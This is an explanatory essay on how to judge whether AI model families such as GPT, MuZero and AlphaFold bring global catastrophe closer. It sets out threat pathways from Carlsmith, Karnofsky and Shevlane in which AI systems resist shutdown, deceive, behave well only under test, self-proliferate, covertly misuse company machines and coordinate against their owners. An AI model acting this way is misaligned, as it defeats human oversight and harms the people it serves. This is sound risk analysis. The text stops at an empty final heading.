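# How to tell whether a family of AI models is a step toward global catastrophe

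## What does it mean to call a model family a step toward catastrophe?

A model family is a series of AI models that share one basic method. The GPT models, which learn from text, are one family. AlphaZero and MuZero, which learn to plan in games, form another with their successors. Some researchers think progress in certain families brings a global catastrophe closer, meaning mass death across countries or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Others think the same progress is impressive engineering but doesn't extend beyond the models' tasks.

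Both views appeared in a September 2021 online chat in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, took questions from invited guests, who were anonymous by default. His employer, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the transcript on November 11 (MIRI, 2021). Yudkowsky predicted that researchers would one day face an inscrutable model that would kill everyone "if turned up further". One participant found this possible but not very plausible. The participant wrote that GPT was not going to kill everyone however much computing power it was given, at least short of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work). The participant allowed that other systems might be different, but asked, "But what kind of system would?" Even a GPT with the senses of a self-driving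 car seemed too limited to the participant.

Yudkowsky answered that AlphaZero and MuZero improve with more computing power, and he thought AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does too. He said that GPT-3, the leading GPT model at the time, did not, so he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero.

Neither Yudkowsky nor the participant thought that a scaled-up GPT-3 would end the world. But "would it kill us?" can refer to at least three claims. *Present danger* means that a model could contribute to catastrophe as it exists now. *Danger when scaled* means that the same method would become dangerous with more computing power, data or training. *Contribution to a later system* means that a method is harmless alone but supplies a part that a dangerous system would need. The participant denied danger when scaled and, with the self-driving example, also wondered about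 contribution to a later system. Yudkowsky's reply was about what a future system would resemble, not whether MuZero itself would become dangerous.

### Training, compute and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" to mean a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as a prediction, a classification or a passage of text. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, largely determine the output. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights in response to examples. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, even a model's developers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

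A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Models in the MuZero family rely on reinforcement learning from the start, with success in the game as the reward.

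Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, often counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-3 looks plainly wrong if it refers to training compute, because OpenAI made GPT-3 by training a much larger version of an earlier model, and it was much better. He probably meant compute during use. MuZero can search further ahead when given more time on a move, while GPT-3 did a fixed amount of work for each piece of text and had no obvious way to use more. Critics objected that people were already getting better answers out of GPT-3 by sampling many attempts and keeping the best, or by having it work through a problem in steps. Bengio and colleagues call spending more compute during use "inference-time scaling". Anyone who says that a model family "scales" should therefore specify whether they mean with training compute or with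 compute during use, and what gets better.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions rather than a single answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent adapts as it goes, interacts with its environment (for example, by creating files or acting on the web) and works with little or no human oversight. MuZero fits part of this description, but its environment is a game. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers can turn it into an agent by adding software that supplies memory, tools and permission to use them, so the training method does not determine whether a family yields agents. For the same reason, it helps to distinguish a model from the finished system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface,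 web access and other components.

Mass death needs little explanation as a catastrophe, but loss of control is vaguer. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Both outcomes come at the end of a chain of steps, called a threat pathway, and a model may matter to one step but not to the others.

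### Each claim on its own

The three claims can come apart, though real cases are seldom perfectly clean.

Present danger does not require general ability. The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 state-of-the-art AI tools for biology by their potential for misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of them came out "Red", the rating for high concern, and several of the 13 can help with such things as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Now imagine a tool of this kind whose accuracy has already reached the limit of what laboratory data allow, and whose design nobody else has any use for. More compute would add nothing, and no later system would inherit anything from it. It could still help the wrong person today. (A Red rating is a judgement of concern.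 It does not show that anyone could get from the tool to a pandemic, and somebody would still have to make the virus.)

The best illustration of danger when scaled is an old and rather obscure program that approximates AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first version that a computer can run. This version samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, and considers only a kind of explanation that is quick to calculate. The paper reported encouraging results in a variety of test environments with chance and hidden information.

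Nobody had reason to fear that program, but its design is not tied to any one task, and more compute brings it nearer to the ideal. Someone who thinks a near-perfect pursuer of reward would be dangerous therefore has grounds to think this method would become dangerous if it were scaled up far enough, even with no new parts. That is an inference from the design, and the experiments are not evidence for or against it. The claim may also be true but of no practical interest if the method would need more compute than anyone will ever own, so a useful claim states how much compute the danger would require.

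The transformer shows how early work can contribute to a later system. It is a neural network design that helps a model weigh which parts of its input matter most, and one of its first uses, in 2017, was translation. A translation program is harmless, and training a larger one on more translated sentences would only make it translate better. But the same design went on to improve image and speech recognition, and Bengio and colleagues trace most of today's leading general-purpose models to it. If one of those models ever plays a part in a catastrophe, the translation researchers will have supplied a component, and no test of their program in 2017 could have revealed that.

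This last claim is also the easiest to make with too little support. A dangerous AI system would need electricity and memory chips too, yet we don't call the power grid a step toward catastrophe. Anyone making the claim has to name the part, explain why a dangerous system would need it, and give some reason to think that a substitute would not have appeared soon anyway.

### What a record score leaves open

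AlphaFold 2 is a good test of all this, because its achievement is beyond dispute. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and predicting the shape from the chain had been an open problem for more than 50 years. Laboratories had worked out about 100,000 structures, often taking months or years for each, while biologists knew of billions of protein sequences. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a blind test that uses newly solved structures that are not yet public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångström in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide, so AlphaFold 2 was typically off by less than the width of an atom, which makes it superhuman at this one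 task.

The protein-structure model takes a protein's sequence and related sequences, sometimes with known structures as templates, and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms, with an estimate of how reliable they are. It doesn't pursue goals or act in the world. A malicious biologist might find a predicted structure useful, but making a weapon would take much more than that, so the case that the model is a present danger is weak.

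Yudkowsky was partly right about scaling, because extra computation does help AlphaFold 2. The network feeds its own output back through the same layers several times, and Jumper and colleagues show that some proteins need more of this processing than others. The correct structure appeared early for one CASP14 target but took nearly the full depth of the network for another. However, the extra computation only improves the predicted structure. A network that can only output the positions of atoms will not gain an unrelated ability, such as writing an email, by refining those positions for longer. AlphaFold 2 is therefore evidence that a model can improve with more computation, but not that it becomes dangerous as a result.

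Contribution is harder to dismiss. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how RFdiffusion, a tool that designs new proteins, combines a generative model with structure prediction from RoseTTAFold, a program similar in function to AlphaFold 2. Structure prediction thus became a component of design. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that general AI agents and specialised biological tools may together create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. The agent could choose the tool, prepare its inputs, interpret the results and pass them to the next tool, work that otherwise takes an expert. The Forum calls these risks preliminary, and much of its brief concerns what agents may do rather than what has been measured. But if the Forum is right, testing each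 component separately will miss part of the danger.

Even "one domain" has no sharp boundary. Bengio and colleagues class a chess program as narrow AI but count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, from finding where small molecules bind to designing certain peptides. That makes it general within biochemistry, which is not the kind of generality that worried anyone in the 2021 chat.

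In the same conversation, Yudkowsky recalled saying in 2008 that a superintelligence would be able to solve protein folding, and being doubted. AlphaFold 2, a program far below superintelligence, had now solved it. He took this as support for his wider view that machines can solve problems that look forbidding to people. Whether or not he is right, using AlphaFold 2 as evidence of how hard a problem was does not make it a part of anything dangerous.

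The 0.96 ångström figure doesn't answer any of these questions, and neither do record scores in general. All 57 tools in the RAND index were state of the art, yet 13 were rated Red, 15 were rated Amber, which calls for a case-by-case assessment, and 29 received neither rating. A high score on a task is little evidence of harm until we know what the task can be used for. To judge whether a family would become dangerous when scaled, we need results at several levels of compute rather than a single score, and some reason to think the improvement carries over to abilities that matter. A family's contribution lies in its method, which other people may reuse for purposes the original test didn't cover.

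Scores have a further problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. Leading systems can also do very well on hard problems and then fail at easier ones. So a high score may exaggerate even the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Why it matters which claim is meant

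A company about to release a model has to ask first whether the model is dangerous now. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The developers did this without having shown that the models were dangerous.

Limits on future training runs rest on a different argument. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a halt to further large training runs, and when an interviewer objected that existing systems were not yet dangerous, he replied that nobody was saying they were. In the *Full Transcript* of his appearance on the podcast *Bankless*, he makes a similar distinction, saying "This thing alone cannot end the world" but that some of the money pouring into AI would probably end up accomplishing something. Showing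 that today's model is harmless therefore doesn't answer him, but he does need evidence about where the method leads. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

The claim that a model family contributes to catastrophe is awkward for researchers because it can apply to work that is harmless in itself. Yudkowsky argued in the 2021 chat that AI laboratories should let their staff keep discoveries private without harming their careers. He thought that if laboratories waited until a system was obviously going to scale to AGI, almost all the prerequisites would already be public. By that reasoning, withholding a finished model does little good once the paper explaining the method is out. But keeping discoveries private also prevents other scientists,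 including those who study safety, from checking or building on the work.

The same claim can also reverse a worry about one family. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an online essay written after GPT-3, contrasts the common fear that larger language models would start an arms race with the argument that money spent on scaling transformers might otherwise have gone to approaches more likely to produce a dangerous AI, such as reverse-engineering the human neocortex. If so, enthusiasm for GPT would have delayed dangerous AI, but if GPT was itself the faster route, the same spending would have hastened it.

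## What would an AI system need to do harm on a global scale?

All three claims about a model family involve a catastrophe, so anyone making one of them needs to explain how the catastrophe would happen. Most explanations follow one of two threat pathways. Either people use a model to cause mass harm, or an AI system gains power against the wishes of the people who run it. The two pathways require quite different things of the model.

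### People using a model to cause mass harm

This pathway begins with a person or group that wants to kill a very large number of people. They get access to a capable model and get it to help, perhaps by getting around its safeguards. The model supplies something they lack, such as expert knowledge or skilled work on a computer. They do the rest themselves, including any physical work, before the authorities notice. The harm then has to spread faster than anyone can contain it.

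A model doesn't need goals or the ability to act on its own to help a group do harm on a global scale. If the group lacks only information, a model that just answers questions is enough. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) points out that users can supply abilities a model lacks, or get them from hired workers or other AI systems. A model's inability to do something is therefore reassuring only if its likely users can't do it either.

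The same paper observes that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. How reassuring this is depends on why they fail. A model that helps with one step adds little risk if groups usually fail at several steps, but it could add a great deal if most of them fail at that one.

Shevlane and colleagues also use a lower threshold than global catastrophe. They count a risk as extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or cause serious political disruption such as a war between states. An attack could meet that threshold without coming close to causing mass death across countries. Whether the harm grows to that scale depends on how it spreads and how well people respond, and the model may have little influence on either.

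### A system gaining power against its operators' wishes

The most careful account of the other pathway is by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. He concentrates on systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The system doesn't have to be better at all of them.
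- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness* means that this model of the world is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Roughly, the system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a person could, and it would use the answer in its plans.

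By these definitions, MuZero is an agentic planner because it learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. AlphaGo, an earlier program that plays the board game Go, is also an agentic planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A model like GPT-3 may well write an excellent business plan when asked, but that doesn't make it an agentic planner, because writing a plan is not the same as choosing actions to achieve something. Carlsmith left open whether such a model might do some planning internally while it generates text, which we can't determine from its output alone.

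Carlsmith argues that a system with all three properties would have reason to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. If its objectives differed from what its developers intended, it would have reason to acquire money, computing power or influence, and to avoid being switched off, even if it had no hatred of people. Radioactive contamination from an ordinary accident is hard to clean up, but such a system would also have reason to work against the people trying to contain it.

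Carlsmith breaks the pathway into six premises and gives his own rough probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
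| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

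Carlsmith's fifth premise is that the harm grows into a global catastrophe, which he doesn't take for granted. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and falls far short of ending human control. To end it, a system might steal or earn money, rent computing power, break into other computers, recruit human helpers or take over automated factories. Each of these has limits. Scientific research can require laboratories and workers, which are hard to hide. The value of hacking skill depends on the defences of the time. And a system that outperforms the best individual might still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including AI systems that do what they are told.

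### Does the system have to be superintelligent?

Many people think the second pathway requires superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly everything, and some sceptics reject the pathway for that reason. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build such a system or whether one is possible, and that just scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years.

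In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could win by being numerous, even if they never become much cleverer than people, because training a model takes far more computation than running one. He imagines a system that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, and assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used to train the system could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, equivalent to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and those copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

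The argument depends less on the exact figure than on the copies being as useful as skilled people and working together against humanity. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would still be about 30 million of them. Karnofsky assumes the copies would work together against humanity and leaves the question of why to other essays. He argues here only that a population like this *could* defeat us if it tried.

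People could switch off the servers, which Karnofsky thinks would make things harder for the AI systems but not hopeless. The systems might get human allies to rent property and computers for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its machines for something else. Having many companies and governments with their own AI might not help either, if the systems coordinated with one another instead of with their owners. He compares the systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning.

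This only weakens Newport's objection. A catastrophe may not require superintelligence, but Karnofsky's copies still need human-like skill in research and planning across a very wide range of work. The arithmetic shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that current methods can produce such skill.

### Ability, affordances and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities to look for in a model. They leave out generally useful skills such as understanding text, although those may matter too.

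| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Make people believe false things, and keep track of what it must hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence among many competing actors |
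| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to make new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps, and adapt when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, or make the people building them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
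| Self-proliferation | Escape its surroundings, earn money and run copies of itself elsewhere |

According to the paper, the riskiest cases are likely to combine several of these capabilities. A group that can plan for itself may need only weapons skills from an AI system, but a system acting against its operators would have to do its own planning and probably hide some of what it does. A danger score that gave one point for each capability would therefore be misleading.

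To do harm on a global scale, an AI system would need ability, affordances (the tools, access and permissions it has) and propensity (what it tends to do). Two equally able models can pose very different dangers if they differ in the other two conditions. For example, a model that can break into computers can't attack anything outside its own machine if that machine has no network connection. With a connection, it could, but it may have no tendency to. A criminal who steals a copy might connect it to the internet and train it not to refuse.

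Propensity also means something different on each pathway. A system that seeks power tends to pursue aims its operators didn't give it. With misuse, people supply the aim, and what matters is how readily the model refuses to help. A perfectly obedient model would therefore be safer with respect to power-seeking but more dangerous in the hands of people who want to cause harm.

The conditions affect one another. A model capable of self-proliferation could get itself more access than its developers gave it, and one with situational awareness could behave well only during tests. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that if a model's abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or bad tendencies, developers should treat it as highly dangerous, and release it only with very strong controls and very strong evidence about its behaviour. The rule is deliberately pessimistic,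 so a model can count as highly dangerous without being likely to do any harm. Developers who follow it could still underestimate a model's danger, because somebody may later connect the model to a tool that didn't exist when they assessed it.

### Which step is the bottleneck?

An example with invented numbers shows why some improvements matter much more than others. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps: devising a method, carrying it out, and getting past the people who would stop it. If their chances of success are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.5, the chance of all three succeeding is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

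Now suppose a new model raises the first chance to 0.9. That may be a big advance in its field, but the overall chance rises only to 0.0045. Suppose instead that the model raises only the second chance, from 0.01 to 0.2. The second step still fails four times out of five, but the overall chance rises to 0.05, twenty times its original value.

The second step is the bottleneck. Perfect help with it would multiply the overall chance of success by 100, while perfect help with the first step could only double it, because that step already succeeded half the time. A modest score on a bottleneck step can therefore be more alarming than a superhuman score on something people could already do.

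Multiplying the chances of each step is less reliable for estimating the total risk. It is exact only when each number is the chance of a step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*, and people are bad at imagining that. Suppose three steps each have a 0.5 chance of success, but they all succeed if the model is good at planning and all fail if it isn't. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.125, when the true chance that all three succeed is 0.5.

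Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the earlier premises, but he acknowledges that he may not have adjusted them enough. He also worries that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the answer. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this proved much because he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. I would not want to defend any particular figure in that range, and given his caveats, I doubt he would either.

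 With a range that wide, it is more useful to know which premise someone doubts than what total they arrive at.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If there were twenty independent routes, each with a 0.25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 5%. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI because it omits other routes. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives.

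Fixed probabilities also leave out how defenders respond. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in some countries. These responses could make the later steps much harder. But a more capable system would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so it might make fewer attempts that people notice. A period with few incidents could mean that developers had solved the problem, or that the systems had become better at hiding it.

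### Is AI a "normal technology"?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think accounts like these misunderstand how ability relates to power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species with its own plans. A system can be brilliant at a task and control nothing, because power also takes money, authority and access, which people and organisations can withhold. In the terms used above, they think affordances are the main limit on an AI system's power, and that people will keep control of them.

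Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing a method from making products that use it, and both from adoption across the economy. A review of the essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the technology has spread only when large numbers of firms have adopted the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a growing share of people's work will meanwhile consist of controlling AI, and that keeping control will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

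Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference. He said the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made the broader case in October 2026 in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

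One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that AI may spread gradually but argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI will continue to resemble past technologies. The essay still allows that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

Karnofsky's scenario suggests a more specific reply, that general agents gain access by being deployed. An assistant that can read a company's accounts is more useful if it can also make payments, so the company has a reason to grant the permission. Repeated across an economy, such decisions could put AI systems in charge of money, machinery and perhaps weapons without any of them having to break in. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems mostly behave well while this happens, and even slow adoption would then give them power.

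This reply is persuasive about access, but it doesn't show that the systems would misuse that access. It does mean that the argument from "slow" works only if "controllable" is also true. Slowness gives people time to notice mistakes and withdraw permissions, but they may not use it, since Carlsmith expects careless organisations to put competitive pressure on careful ones. The history of electricity is also weak evidence about control, because power stations don't have objectives that would be easier to achieve if their operators couldn't shut them down.

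The two sides disagree less about direction than they appear to. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence is about speed, and it gives good reason to doubt that a new model could take over the world soon after leaving the laboratory. But a model family could still be a step toward catastrophe even if the remaining steps took thirty years.

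According to a participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. This report is second-hand, but the test is sensible because such an assistant would need little of the slow work of building a separate product for each use, and its users would give it access from the first day.

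Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse. A group planning an attack needs only one copy of a sufficiently helpful model and the means to do the rest, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour resilience as the approach to catastrophic risks, which here would mean strengthening the defences an attacker has to get past, whichever model the attacker uses.

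## Was MuZero a step toward dangerous AI?

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced MuZero in 2019, two years before Yudkowsky said he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero than like GPT-3. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero looked ahead using a simulator that applied the rules of the game and gave the exact result of every move. Programmers can write such a simulator for chess, but not for most of what people do. MuZero replaced the simulator with neural networks that learn what to expect (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

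### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero has three parts:

- The *representation function* turns what MuZero has recently observed, such as the last eight positions in a game of Go, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are worth considering (the policy) and how well the game will turn out (the value).

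The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board. It only has to contain whatever helps MuZero predict rewards, values and good moves.

Suppose it is MuZero's turn in Go. The representation function produces a hidden state for the current position, and the prediction function gives each legal move a starting probability. MuZero then runs 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves for both players until it reaches a position it hasn't searched yet. The dynamics function predicts that position's hidden state, the prediction function estimates its value, and MuZero uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the path.

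At each step of a simulation, MuZero follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + P × c × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's average value so far, from 0 to 1, and P is its starting probability. "Visits" counts the simulations that have tried a move, and c is a number that starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second part of the formula favours moves that looked promising at first but that MuZero has rarely tried. Here is an example with invented numbers, after 100 simulations:

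| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.68 |

The next simulation tries C, which has the lowest average but also the fewest visits. If that simulation returns a value of only 0.2, C's score drops to 0.64 and the following simulation tries A. By the end, most of the visits have gone to the moves whose averages stayed highest, and MuZero uses the visit counts to choose its real move.

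MuZero learns without human games, by playing against itself and going back over the stored games. From a stored position, it predicts five moves ahead. Training then adjusts all three functions so that the predicted policy is closer to the visit counts from the search, the predicted value is closer to the eventual result, and the predicted reward is closer to the points scored. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so learning to imitate the search improves the first guess, which improves the next search. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 16 to train on them.

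### Results in 60 games

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with less computation for each position it examined. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program, which did no planning. MuZero beat the human testers in 51 of the 57 games.

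But MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. A player has to get through a long series of jumps and ladders before earning any points, so MuZero probably had almost nothing to learn from. It also did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied how long the trained program could search. In Go, MuZero had trained with about 0.1 seconds per move, but it kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds, and it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, which had perfect knowledge of the rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suggest that the learned model was less accurate there, which would limit how much planning could help. More search during *training* also helped in Ms. Pac-Man, the only game in which they tested this. Yudkowsky's remark that MuZero scales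 with computing power is therefore clearly right about Go but only weakly right about Atari.

### The case for alarm

A planner that needs a simulator can work only where somebody has written one. MuZero removed that restriction, and Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that this would open the way to real-world uses, having named robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas that earlier planners couldn't enter directly. (The claim that MuZero didn't know the rules needs a small qualification. On its real turns, the game told it which moves were legal. It had to do without that help inside the search.)

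MuZero also chooses actions by their predicted consequences. Such a system will pursue whatever actions its model predicts will earn the most reward, including ones its designers never thought of. This produces surprising and excellent moves in Go, but the same procedure would also find actions such as deceiving someone or disabling a safeguard in a setting where they would raise the score, if the model were good enough to predict their effects.

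Finally, MuZero's owner can improve its play without any new ideas, by paying for more training or longer searches. Together, these properties describe a general method for pursuing a goal, and nothing in the learning procedure is specific to Go.

### What kept MuZero inside its games

MuZero's training method still needed things that only games provide, including a score. A program can check who won a game of Go, and winning is exactly what the designers want, but nobody has a comparable score for running a hospital.

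MuZero also needed a great deal of practice. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. AlphaZero played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues calculated in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. A robot or a trading program can't make that many mistakes while it learns.

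MuZero's small set of actions is less reassuring than it seems. It had at most 18 joystick actions in Atari, but a mouse and keyboard don't offer many more at any one moment, and people can use them to do a great deal of harm.

DeepMind also trained MuZero separately on each game, so the version trained on chess couldn't play Go or use chess to learn about anything else. No version had any concept of people, so MuZero, like AlphaGo, lacked what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Searching for longer couldn't provide it, because a search through a model of Go covers only Go moves and positions.

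### EfficientZero and the dispute about smooth progress

The need for so much practice was the first of these limits to weaken. Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a modified MuZero that learned from 100,000 steps (400,000 frames), or about two hours, of play in each of 26 Atari games.

| Program | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| SPR, the previous best | 2 hours | 70% | 42% |
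| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| DQN, an earlier Atari program | 925 hours | 220% | 96% |

Most of the gain came from training EfficientZero to compare the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. The original MuZero learned how a game works only from rewards, values and moves, which provide little information at each step. Without the comparison, EfficientZero's mean score fell to 88%. The other two changes were to predict the total reward over several steps, instead of exactly when each point is scored, and to re-evaluate old games using the current networks.

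Yudkowsky raised the result in a November 2021 written debate with Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop ways to train AI from human feedback. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress in any area where many people were working and a lot of money was at stake. Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, if the result was real, flatly contradicted this. He considered MuZero's line of research the most AGI-like in the field, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

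They first had to work out how big the jump was. Yudkowsky argued that a ratio of scores means little, and that it is more useful to measure how much more play the older program would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that it would need about four times as much to catch up with a version of MuZero that reuses old games. Christiano suspected the true figure was higher, but a fourfold gain didn't surprise him much, because he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of roughly four times and two times.

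Christiano also disputed the comparison with MuZero, which DeepMind hadn't designed to learn from two hours of play. The record for that amount of play belonged to SPR, from a much smaller academic group, and SPR already learned by predicting its own hidden states. EfficientZero combined that idea with MuZero's search, and Christiano thought most specialists would have expected the combination to do well. In the EfficientZero paper, Ye and colleagues describe their main change as quite similar to SPR's, which supports him.

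Richard Ngo, another participant, questioned this reply, asking why DeepMind had left such an easy improvement to others when it seemed to regard efficient learning and Atari as parts of the path to AGI. Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours had little economic value and was nothing like the way people learn them. Yudkowsky responded that the last step before AGI might also come from an area few people had worked on. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected any method close to transforming the world to have attracted far more investment beforehand than language models had in 2021.

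Christiano had the stronger argument about EfficientZero itself, which was a large gain on a test that few people were trying hard to beat. But one Atari paper couldn't settle whether the decisive method will come from a crowded field. He said he would be really surprised if this paper became a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning work for robots. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control, where an action is a quantity, such as the force on a joint, instead of a choice from a list. That is a step toward robotics, though far short of what he described. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by other researchers who adapted MuZero to environments with an element of chance and to video compression.

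### Learning inside an imagined world

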